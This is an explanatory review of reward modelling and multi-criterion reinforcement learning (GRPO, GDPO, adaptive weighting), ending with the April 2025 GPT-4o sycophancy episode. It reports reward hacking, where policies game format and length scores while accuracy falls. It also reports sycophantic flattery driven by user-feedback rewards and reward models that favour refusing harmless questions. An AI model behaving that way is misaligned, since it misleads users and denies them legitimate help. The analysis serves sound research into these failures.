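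Even when the mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than the specialists'. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a smaller margin means less certainty, which seems appropriate for a model that learned to prefer full answers from one half of its data and refusals from the other. If all margins shrank by the same factor, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo the shrinkage. The shrinkage would matter more if a developer added the score to another reward without rescaling it.

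The dataset may also exaggerate the conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found that a reward model trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF gave high scores for refusing questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" A second reward model, not used in the training, gave the same refusals low scores. The problem did not arise with BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts really are harmful. Annotation rules can avoid some of this. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, if two answers are equally harmless, the one that offers more guidance scores higher.

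### Looking for the conflict inside the network

Tanwar and Atanasova then examined individual neurons, the units in a network's intermediate layers. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given text. For each specialist, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that specialist's own data. They set those activations to zero, which is called ablation, and ran the tests again.

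Zeroing the selected neurons lowered the harmless-only models' scores by 12 to 13 points on harmlessness tasks and raised them by about one point on helpfulness tasks. It lowered the helpful-only models' scores by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and raised them by 5 on harmlessness tasks. Zeroing randomly chosen neurons lowered scores less. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that the selected neurons promote the objective the model was trained on and suppress the other one.

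The losses support the first half of that inference. The gains have a simpler explanation. Ablation moved most scores towards the level of guessing, and almost any damage will improve a model's score on a test it gets systematically wrong. In the harmless-only models, accuracy on XSTest fell from 99% to 71% where refusing was right and rose from 6% to 33% where answering was right.

The two specialists also relied on many of the same neurons. About half of the neurons selected in at least one specialist were selected in both, compared with 30% for random draws from the same layers. Some of this overlap may arise because both specialists started from the same pretrained network, and a neuron that is active on almost any text would be selected in both. In the mixed models, zeroing the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while zeroing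 either group of neurons selected in only one specialist lowered them by at most 1.2. The shared group is about twice as large as either of the other two, but that difference is far too small to explain the larger drop.

These neurons matter, but they might carry information that both objectives need. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching, copying each specialist's activations into the mixed model. A task scored +1 if both patches changed the results in the same direction, −1 if they changed them in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. For the shared neurons, the average score was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks and −0.04 on helpfulness tasks. For randomly chosen neurons, the averages were +0.38 and +0.09.

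The shared neurons pushed the mixed model in opposite directions, but the effect was clear only on harmlessness tasks, where the specialists prefer opposite answers anyway. The measure is also noisy. A second random baseline on the same eight tasks was 0.00 instead of +0.38. The experiment makes it plausible that the objectives compete for the same neurons, but it doesn't establish that this competition causes the loss of accuracy. Showing that would require separating the objectives and seeing accuracy recover.

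### One rating or five

An earlier comparison used a much larger model and criteria that conflict less. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 70B on the HelpSteer2 ratings, one with a head for each of the five attributes and one that predicted only helpfulness. The helpfulness-only version scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the five-attribute version scored 92.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that using a single rating removes the risk of conflict between attributes and the need to choose weights for them.

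The difference is too small to support a strong conclusion. Helpfulness alone led by 2.2 points on ordinary chat, or about eight of 358 pairs, and trailed by 1.3 points on difficult chat, or about six of 456. The result also doesn't show that narrow criteria work better, since helpfulness is the broadest of the five. An annotator who rates helpfulness has already considered whether the answer is correct and coherent, and so combines these criteria without a formula.

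Adding a different kind of supervision did help. For the same pairs of answers, annotators had also said which one they preferred and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 3. Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair by this strength. Training on these preferences from scratch gave 92.7, but starting from the helpfulness-only model gave 93.7. Extrapolating the change in the model's parameters beyond where training had stopped raised this to 94.1. The preferences contain information that the ratings lack. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

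### Attribute ratings that improve the overall score

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* takes the combination further by training on preferences and attributes at the same time. One network has a preference head with weights $w_S$ and a set of attribute heads with weights $W_M$. The loss is the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top [f(x,y_c) - f(x,y_r)]\big) + \big\lVert W_M^\top f(x',y') - \mathbf{a} \big\rVert^2$$

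The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs. The second is the squared error in predicting the attribute ratings $\mathbf{a}$ of an answer $y'$ to a prompt $x'$, which may come from a different dataset. Both terms change the shared representation $f$. After training, a developer can use the preference head, the average of the attribute heads, or both.

The researchers tested whether this prevents reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts. They trained reward models from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and optimised answers against them on prompts from another dataset. A larger "gold" reward model, trained on that dataset, then scored the answers. A training reward that rises while the gold score falls indicates hacking. The researchers optimised answers both with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO, and with best-of-n, which samples up to 405 answers and keeps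 the one with the highest reward.

Two earlier remedies for reward hacking each failed under one of these procedures. Averaging the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models worked better than either remedy. But in the best-of-n test, this average did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weak. The jointly trained model beat all of them in both tests. Its preference head alone did about as well as all its heads together, so training on the attribute ratings helped even when they were left out of the reward.

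For this experiment, the researchers kept only the rated answers that also appeared in the preference data, so the joint model had extra labels but no extra text. This makes the comparison unusually clean. But the benefit may be greatest for weak models. When the researchers repeated the test with the larger Mistral 7B, the ordinary preference model showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, although the joint model still did better.

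Training policies with the ordinary preference model as the reward raised only the complexity and verbosity scores of their responses, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Training with the joint model's preference head raised all five. These scores came from the joint model's own attribute heads, so they favour the joint model. In a more independent check with GPT-4o as the judge, policies trained with the joint model also won 71 to 76% of comparisons against policies trained with the ordinary one.

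Both kinds of head also became more accurate. The table gives scores on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50.

| Base model and data | Preferences only | Joint, preference head | Attributes only | Joint, attribute heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
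| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

In these runs, the joint model was trained on more text than either of the models it was compared with, so some of the gain may come from the additional data. The safety scores support this explanation. With HelpSteer2, the preference head's accuracy on safety rose by about 15 points for both base models, even though HelpSteer2 has no safety attribute and its creators excluded unsafe prompts. In a smaller test that added no new data because the preference pairs were derived from the attribute ratings, joint training still raised the attribute heads' scores from 51.3 to 56.8 on HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 on UltraFeedback.

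The attribute heads seem to improve because preference data reduces their noise. In pairs with the same style but different content, the predicted difference in complexity should be close to zero. In the model trained only on attributes, this difference had a variance of 1.29, larger than the variance for helpfulness, so style could easily decide the total score. Joint training reduced the variance in complexity to 0.11.

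### Why the two kinds of training should help each other

The paper offers two theorems. The first concerns a fully trained joint model. If $r_s$ is the preference score of an answer and $r_m$ the average of its attribute scores, then

$$r_m \ge c\, r_s - \varepsilon$$

A high preference score thus guarantees a minimum for the average attribute score. The constant $c$ is positive only if the attributes, taken together, correlate positively with people's preferences. The guarantee is also useless if ε is larger than the differences between answers, and the theorem does not specify how large ε is in practice.

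According to the second theorem, joint training reduces the error of both kinds of head. Each task provides information about the parameters of the shared network. If $\mathcal{I}$ measures that information, adding a task gives

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{joint}} = \mathcal{I}_{\text{single}} + \Delta$$

where Δ is positive, so the parameters become less uncertain. The proof assumes that the network has enough capacity and training for any systematic error to be negligible. It therefore leaves out the main danger of adding a task, which is that the task pulls the parameters somewhere else.

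A simple calculation puts the danger back in. Suppose a designer estimates one parameter from $n$ examples, with an error variance of $1/n$. A second task supplies $n$ more examples, but its ideal value for the parameter differs by $b$. Averaging the two estimates halves the variance and introduces a bias of $b/2$, so the expected squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2n} + \frac{b^2}{4}$$

This is smaller than the original $1/n$ only if $b^2 < 2/n$. The second task therefore helps if its ideal value is within 0.14 of the first task's with 100 examples, or within 0.014 with 10,000. An additional criterion is most useful when it resembles the main one and when data on the main one are scarce. In the table above, adding attributes raised the preference head's score more with 40,000 pairs than with 400,000 (6.8 points versus 4.6 for Gemma, and 9.3 versus 3.5 for Mistral). The attribute datasets also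 differed, so this is only suggestive.

The weight of the attribute term also matters. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 10, and the preference head did better than ordinary training at every weight except 10, where it did slightly worse.

### Attributes and preferences at equal size

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, directly compared a version of their reward head trained on ratings of 19 attributes with one trained on preference pairs. The head starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a set of scores, as image generators turn noise into a picture. They repeat this 32 times to get a spread of possible scores, then average them. The full attribute dataset had 569,000 examples, so they also trained a version on half of it to match the 273,000 preference pairs.

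| Test | 19 attributes, all data | 19 attributes, half | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 65.6 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| PPE Preference | 62.5 | 61.3 | 63.0 |
| RMB, pairs | 78.0 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 63.8 | 63.2 | 62.5 |
| JudgeBench (correctness) | 58.6 | 56.8 | 57.1 |
| RM-Bench | 68.8 | 68.6 | 68.1 |
| Average | 66.2 | 65.1 | 65.8 |

Wang and colleagues describe preferences and attributes as complementary, with preferences better for predicting what people prefer and attributes better for recognising correct answers. Preferences keep their advantage when the datasets are the same size, but the advantage of attributes disappears on JudgeBench and shrinks to 0.7 points on PPE Correctness. Even with the full data, the advantage of attributes comes almost entirely from one of the five tasks in PPE Correctness, a programming test on which attributes scored 65.3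 and preferences 59.3. On the other four tasks, the two are level on average. The attribute dataset may simply have contained more useful examples of code.

This experiment also can't show whether attributes interfere with each other inside the network, because Wang and colleagues trained only the head, which has about 12 million parameters, and left the network beneath it unchanged. They took that network from an existing reward model that had learned from preferences, so even the attribute version benefited from both kinds of training.

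A further test seems to favour using more attributes. A version with 19 attributes scored 63.9 on RewardBench 2, while one with five scored 54.6 after training on a similar amount of data. But the five-attribute version was trained on data from a single source and the 19-attribute version on data from many, so the variety of the data could also explain the gap.

### When additional criteria help a reward model

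*RMB* distinguishes criteria that serve the same objective from objectives that can conflict, which accounts for much of the disagreement. Correctness and verbosity are usually sub-goals of helpfulness, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness can require opposite answers to the same request. Its evidence for this conflict is weak. Among the ten best reward models, those that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, but picking the ten best overall produces such a pattern even without any conflict, because a model that is mediocre on one criterion can only make the list by being very good on the other. The distinction does fit the experiments, though. Attributes that mostly agree with overall preference improved the joint model, while HH-RLHF's two kinds of label, which often disagree about refusing, lowered accuracy in all six of Tanwar and Atanasova's base models.

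Those mixed models also had only one head. When the two parts of the data conflicted, the model had to infer from the prompt which standard applied. Separate heads would let it score a refusal separately under each standard. None of these papers trained a shared network with one head for each part of HH-RLHF, though this would show whether the harm comes from sharing the network or from sharing the score.

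*HelpSteer2-Preference* found a slight loss from using five attributes, which is compatible with the gains from joint training. The attributes were part of its final score, so verbosity and complexity could distort it. In joint training, the best results against reward hacking came from a preference head that was trained alongside the attributes but scored responses without them. A designer can therefore collect many ratings to train the reward model and still reward the policy on a single score. Interference between the policy's own criteria during its training is a separate problem.

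## What is lost when scores are added into one number

In standard GRPO, a policy gets feedback on an answer only through the answer's advantage, which is computed from the total reward. Adding the scores therefore discards information, even if every criterion is sensible and every score is accurate. Some of these losses have a large effect on training, though others have none.

### Different answers with the same total

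Suppose a reward has three pass-or-fail criteria with equal weights: accuracy, format and length. A correct answer that is too long and badly formatted gets 1 point, and so does a wrong answer that is too long but well formatted. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image-captioning models, proves that GRPO cannot distinguish such answers. An answer's scores affect its advantage only through their weighted sum, so any two sets of scores with the same weighted sum lead to the same advantage.

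Other weights can remove some of these ties. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, all eight combinations of passes and fails have different totals. Graded scores would still produce ties, since losing 0.1 on the first criterion would cancel out gaining 0.2 on the second.

If the weights express exactly how much the developer values each criterion, two answers with the same total are equally good, and a tie between them isn't a mistake. A tie also doesn't stop the policy from learning both criteria. The difference between a rollout's total and the group's average is the weighted sum of the differences on each criterion, so without the division by the standard deviation, the update is the weighted sum of the updates that the criteria would produce separately. If the group also contains a rollout that is both correct and well formatted and another that is neither, the policy still learns both criteria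 from the difference between them.

*Chart Deep Research in LVLMs via Parallel Relative Policy Optimization* (Tang, Gaoyang and colleagues, 2026) argues that summing rewards makes the advantages from different criteria cancel. Its method computes a separate advantage and loss for each criterion, then adds the losses. But GRPO's loss is proportional to the advantage until the policy has moved far enough from the one that produced the rollouts for a cap to apply. Until then, adding the losses is the same as adding the advantages, so the advantages still cancel, only one step later. The main difference from GRPO is that each criterion has its own normalization.

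### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, Nvidia, 2026) shows the effect of GRPO's normalization with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail criteria. If the totals are 0 and 1, the standard deviation (dividing by one less than the number of rollouts) is 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the difference and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. A rollout that meets both criteria therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that meets only one.

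Liu and colleagues propose normalizing each criterion before adding. The table compares the two procedures.

| Scores of rollout 1 | Scores of rollout 2 | Totals | Advantages, add first | Advantages, normalize first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | ∓0.71 | ∓0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, 2 | ∓0.71 | ∓1.41 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1, 2 | ∓0.71 | ∓0.71 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

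Normalizing first restores the difference between the first two rows but doesn't resolve the tie in the last one. With two equally weighted criteria, whenever all the totals in a group are equal, one criterion's normalized scores are the negatives of the other's, so they cancel. This happens even in the example Liu and colleagues use to claim that normalizing first can resolve such ties. Their three rollouts each total 1, with scores of 1, 1, 0 on one criterion and 0, 0, 1 on the other. With three or more criteria, the normalized scores need not cancel.

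With only two rollouts, the choice of procedure changes how strongly a prompt affects the update compared with other prompts, but not which rollout gets reinforced. In larger groups, it can also change which rollouts get reinforced.

### Criteria that vary more count for more

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate how much each criterion affects the advantage. If the criteria are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a criterion's score and GRPO's advantage is

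$$\text{corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the criterion's weighted score and σ that of the total. (The formula has a further term if criteria rise and fall together.) In one of their examples, two criteria have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so a developer who gives both the same weight has almost ignored the first.

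How much a score varies depends partly on its units. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with tool use, the correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and the format score from 0 to 1. The variation also depends on how hard the criterion is to meet. A pass-or-fail criterion that a share $p$ of rollouts meets has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 if half of them meet it and 0.1 if one in a hundred does. If every prompt is that hard, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success, and the policy learns nothing about the criterion from those groups. The policy can improve quickly on any criterion it meets about half the time.

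Ichihara and colleagues trained three small models to translate English into readable Japanese, scoring accuracy and readability separately. With Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One output was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. A model judge rated the trained model's output better than the untrained model's only 36% of the time. When the researchers normalized each criterion separately, accuracy and readability both rose slightly, to 0.66 and 0.69, and the judge rated the trained model's output better 69% of the time.

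The weighted sum was only part of the problem. The measure of Japanese readability was also flawed, since it gave English text a score of 0.99. Normalizing helped because the flawed score varied more than the accuracy score and so lost influence. If the flawed score had varied less, normalizing would have given it more influence.

### How GDPO works

GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It normalizes each criterion as Ichihara and colleagues had done a few months earlier, and adds a second normalization:

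1. The policy produces a group of rollouts for each prompt, and every rollout gets a separate score on each criterion.
2. For each criterion, GDPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
3. It multiplies the results by the weights and adds them up for each rollout.
4. It normalizes these sums again, this time across all the prompts in the batch.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 compute

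$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}(r_{1k}, \dots, r_{Gk})}{\text{std}(r_{1k}, \dots, r_{Gk})}$$

Step 4 keeps the advantages from growing with the number of criteria. When Liu and colleagues left it out, some runs failed to converge.

The next table applies steps 2 and 3 to the four rollouts of the mathematics assistant from the first section, with a weight of 1 for every criterion.

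| Rollout | Accuracy | Clarity | Concision | Format | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, clear, long | +1.0 | +0.4 | −1.1 | 0 | +0.3 | +1 |
| B: right, muddled, long | +1.0 | −1.6 | −0.8 | 0 | −1.4 | −1 |
| C: wrong, clear, short | −1.0 | +1.1 | +1.3 | 0 | +1.4 | +1 |
| D: wrong, fairly clear, short | −1.0 | +0.1 | +0.7 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |

GRPO gave the best correct solution and a wrong one the same advantage, while GDPO favours the wrong one. The rollouts differed less on clarity and concision than on accuracy, but normalizing gave these two criteria as much influence as accuracy. With a weight of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.1 for each of the others, both correct solutions would rank highest. Under GDPO, a criterion's weight better reflects its influence, but the developer still has to choose the right weights. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), which trains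 a separate policy for each criterion, makes the related criticism that GDPO is an implicit form of reward weighting and remains vulnerable to conflicts between criteria.

### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen models to call external tools and averaged the results over five runs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 30.2% accuracy and used the correct format 76.3% of the time when trained with GRPO, compared with 32.8% and 80.7% when trained with GDPO.

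They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which likewise distinguishes totals of 1 from totals of 2. Accuracy was 29.3%, and the model never used the correct format. A likely reason is that the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward. The division had magnified the difference between rollouts in groups where they differed only in format. Without it, those groups had little effect on the update.

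In mathematics, the reward had one criterion for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows average accuracy across five problem sets and results on AIME, the hardest of the five.

| Model | Training | Accuracy, five sets | Accuracy, AIME | AIME answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | None | 51.7% | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| | GRPO | 51.8% | 23.1% | 10.8% |
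| | GDPO | 55.0% | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | None | 68.0% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| | GRPO | 68.3% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 68.9% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 71.8% | 63.7% | 71.3% |
| | GRPO | 70.6% | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| | GDPO | 70.9% | 56.9% | 0.1% |

GDPO kept more answers within the limit than GRPO in all fifteen pairings of a model with a problem set. It was more accurate in ten and less accurate in four. Accuracy rose by an average of about three points for the smallest model but well under one point for the other two, which hardly supports Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO.

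Both methods also left all three models less accurate on AIME than they had been before training. With the smallest model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps under either method, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under GDPO, but under GRPO it declined again after about 400 steps. Normalizing each criterion therefore doesn't prevent a policy from optimizing the easy criterion first.

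Reducing the weight of the easy criterion had little effect. With the 7B model, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. In GRPO, the weight has little effect partly because when every rollout gets a problem wrong, the totals differ only in the length reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the length weight. More generally, a policy can fully satisfy an easy criterion even at a low weight if nothing else in the reward opposes it strongly enough. Liu and colleagues had more success with a gate that gave the length reward only for correct answers.

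Their programming experiment bears directly on whether an extra criterion helps. They trained the 7B model first with two criteria, the share of tests passed and a gated length reward, and then with a third that rewarded code for running without errors. These are averages over four sets of problems:

| Method | Tests passed, two criteria | Tests passed, three | Programs with errors, two criteria | Programs with errors, three |
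|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.9% | 61.9% | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| GDPO | 63.4% | 62.0% | 19.6% | 12.8% |

The third criterion reduced errors by about seven points under both methods. But the share of tests passed rose by a point under GRPO and fell by 1.4 points under GDPO, where it declined on all four sets. These changes in pass rate are small, but they suggest that how much a criterion hurts other results depends on both the criterion and how the algorithm combines the scores.

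### Criteria that nearly every rollout meets

A criterion that every rollout meets has no effect on training under either method. *JudgePanel* (2026) objects that GDPO's fixed weights then leave that criterion's weight unused instead of moving it to harder criteria. Normalization across the batch reduces this problem by scaling up what the other criteria contribute. A criterion that nearly every rollout meets is a bigger problem.

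Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts have the right format and eight are correct. GDPO divides by the small standard deviation for format, so the one badly formatted rollout gets a format score of −3.87, while the others get +0.26. For accuracy, correct rollouts get +1 and wrong ones get −1. If the badly formatted rollout is correct, its scores add up to −2.87, while those of a wrong but well-formatted rollout add up to −0.74. Ordinary GRPO would give these two rollouts equal advantages, but GDPO discourages the correct one almost four times as strongly as the wrong one.

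Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, address this by reducing a criterion's weight as its average score approaches the maximum:

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k \,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here $s_k$ is the average score across the batch as a share of the possible range, and γ controls how steeply the weight falls. If the batch looks like the group above and γ is 0.75, format has a weight of 0.125 and accuracy 0.595. The correct rollout then gets +0.11 and the wrong one −0.56.

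Wang and colleagues trained a 7B model on mathematics with rewards for correctness and brevity, repeating the training several times for each method. The table shows average accuracy over four problem sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Reduced weight for nearly satisfied criteria | 49.9% | 856 |

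Their method was the only one that beat the untrained model on average, but its standard deviation across runs was 2.1 points, so the gain could be due to chance. On AIME, accuracy still fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. The answers were also much longer than under GDPO, so the method may merely relax the demand for brevity rather than improve training. A comparison with *SAW* (2026), which sets weights by how much the scores vary, offers some evidence that their method does improve training. In Wang and colleagues' test, SAW produced answers of almost the same length and reached 47.4%.

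Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. If a judge gives every solution about 0.8 for clarity, the remaining differences may be random, and normalizing will enlarge them until clarity has as much influence as accuracy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a version of this for single rewards. If the reward contains some noise, the minimum noise in the GRPO update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. *TRiMS* (2026) observed unstable training when only a few rollouts in each group succeeded. It divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, so that a single lucky rollout doesn't receive a very large advantage.

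Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training failures on small hardware, reports a case where separate normalization failed. Verma trained a model to answer questions by searching, with five scores covering answer quality, use of evidence, cost, redundancy and the number of actions. None of the four versions that normalized the scores separately did as well as a gated sum. Verma blames correlated scores, since a thorough search finds better evidence but costs more. Normalization would also have given the cost penalty as much influence as answer quality, which may be enough to explain the failure. One version crashed and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence about the general method, though it does show that separate normalization is not a safe default.

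### Rising reward and falling accuracy

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) documents how quickly a model can start to favor easy criteria over accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 10,000 mathematics problems with equally weighted scores for accuracy, format and length. Answers of up to 2,800 tokens got the full length score, and answers of 3,000 or more got none. Between steps 35 and 40, the model learned to give short, well-formatted answers, which raised the combined score for format and length from 1.19 to 1.88 out of 2. The total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, even though accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

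Equal weights make format and length together worth twice as much as accuracy, so a short, well-formatted, wrong answer earns 2 points, while a correct answer that fails the other two criteria earns 1. Yuan and colleagues attribute the collapse to different answers having the same total, but here the totals differ and the wrong answer scores higher.

A policy has difficulty leaving this state, even though a correct, short and tidy answer would earn 3 points. Groups with no correct answer provide no signal for accuracy. If all problems were equally hard, about 9% of groups of eight would have no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47% at 0.090. Problems differ in difficulty, so the real shares were probably higher.

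Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recomputes the weights during training. It multiplies three factors for each criterion:

$$U_k = \underbrace{\text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar{\mu} - \mu_k)\big)}_{\text{shortfall}} \cdot \underbrace{\Big(1 + \lambda \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}\Big)}_{\text{volatility}} \cdot \underbrace{\text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_k)}_{\text{lack of progress}}$$

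In this formula, $\mu_k$ is the criterion's recent average score, $\bar{\mu}$ is the average over all criteria, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the criterion's scores, and $\Delta_k$ is the latest change in $\mu_k$. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, keeps the factors positive, and $k_s$, λ and $k_p$ are settings. AMRP then rescales the products so that the weights average 1. Suppose accuracy averages 0.25, format and length both average 0.9, all three are pass-or-fail, and none is changing. With the default settings, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.67 and the others about 0.17 each. A short, correctly formatted wrong answer then earns 0.33 points instead of 2.

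The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three problem sets. PPO, the older reinforcement learning algorithm, also estimates advantages from a total reward, but it uses a second network instead of a group of rollouts.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
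| GRPO, accuracy at double weight | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 54.5 |

Under GRPO, training with equal weights reduced the model's accuracy by a third, while adaptive weights raised it above its starting point. Yet the adaptive model has a lower plain mean across the three criteria, 66.8 against 75.4, so choosing a model by that mean would select the less accurate one. Using equal weights amounts to training on the same mean, so GRPO optimized the reward it was given.

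The same equal weights did far less damage under GDPO and PPO, so the algorithm matters as well as the reward. PPO may have preserved accuracy partly because it improved the other criteria less. It raised the format score to 53.5, compared with 94.4 under GRPO, and its length score ended slightly below the untrained model's.

Equal weights can also raise accuracy. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, which had no instruction training, they raised it from 8.5% to 15.9%, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6%. Response length may explain part of the difference between the models. Before training, Qwen3-4B had a length score of 25.8 on AIME and DeepSeek-Math-7B had 60.7. Lower scores mean longer responses, so training could shorten Qwen's reasoning more.

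The harm was also smaller when the criteria agreed. Yuan and colleagues trained two models on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which mostly rose together. Equal weights improved both models on all three, and adaptive weights added only about half a point. When a response could meet one criterion without meeting another, models sometimes met only the easier one. In a task that rewarded correct answers and accurate citations, one policy cited the document containing the answer, Rob Davies, but then wrote a fluent paragraph about a government department that never named him.

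The best-supported claim for adaptive weights is that they outperform bad fixed weights. Yuan and colleagues tried twelve settings of AMRP on Qwen3-4B, and all of them beat equal weights by at least 16.9 points in accuracy. The gain over the untrained model is much less certain, because two settings scored below that model, the default setting had the highest accuracy of the twelve, and the main results come from single runs.

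The study also has no run that rewarded accuracy alone, so it does not show that three well-weighted criteria are better than one. In the worked example above, AMRP gives accuracy 89% of the total weight, which is close to a targeted reward. The study does show that giving too much weight to format and length can ruin a policy.

Adaptive weighting also treats a low score as a sign that the policy needs more training. A criterion can stay low because it's impossible to meet or because the judge is unreliable, and AMRP would raise its weight anyway. The volatility factor makes this worse because it adds weight when scores vary, and random scores vary a lot. ENCORE, the entropy-based method from the second section, instead reduces the weight of safety rules whose ratings are widely spread. To choose between the two approaches, a developer would need to know whether the variation comes from the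 answers or from the judge. Wang and colleagues concede that their own method has a similar limit, since it treats any distance from the maximum score as room for improvement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of an added reward signal going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

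OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules of behaviour and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, and that this signal had been keeping the model from becoming too sycophantic.

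Ichihara and colleagues' formula shows how this could happen even if nobody changed the primary signal's weight. Suppose the primary signal alone determines the advantage, and a developer adds a second signal that is uncorrelated with it and has the same variance. The primary signal's correlation with the advantage falls from 1 to 0.71. It falls further if the new signal rewards the agreeable answers that the primary one penalises. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't said how it computes advantages.

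OpenAI also didn't disclose what the primary signal measured, how many signals there were or how it weighted them before and after the change. It didn't publish a comparison with the same update minus the thumbs signal either. That comparison would matter because the update made other changes too, including to how the model used memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that several may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. It noted that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly. The episode fits the view that an extra criterion can do harm by diluting the others, but it can't show how much of the harm came from the extra criterion.

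In the same account, OpenAI wrote that better and more comprehensive reward signals produce better models, and it did not conclude that it should use fewer signals. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes in more detail a similar signal in another system, a reward model trained on a million examples to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction. The system used it alongside separate models for helpfulness and safety. The reactions were biased against safety, and filtering the data reduced this bias only marginally. Such a signal can therefore conflict with another criterion from the start.

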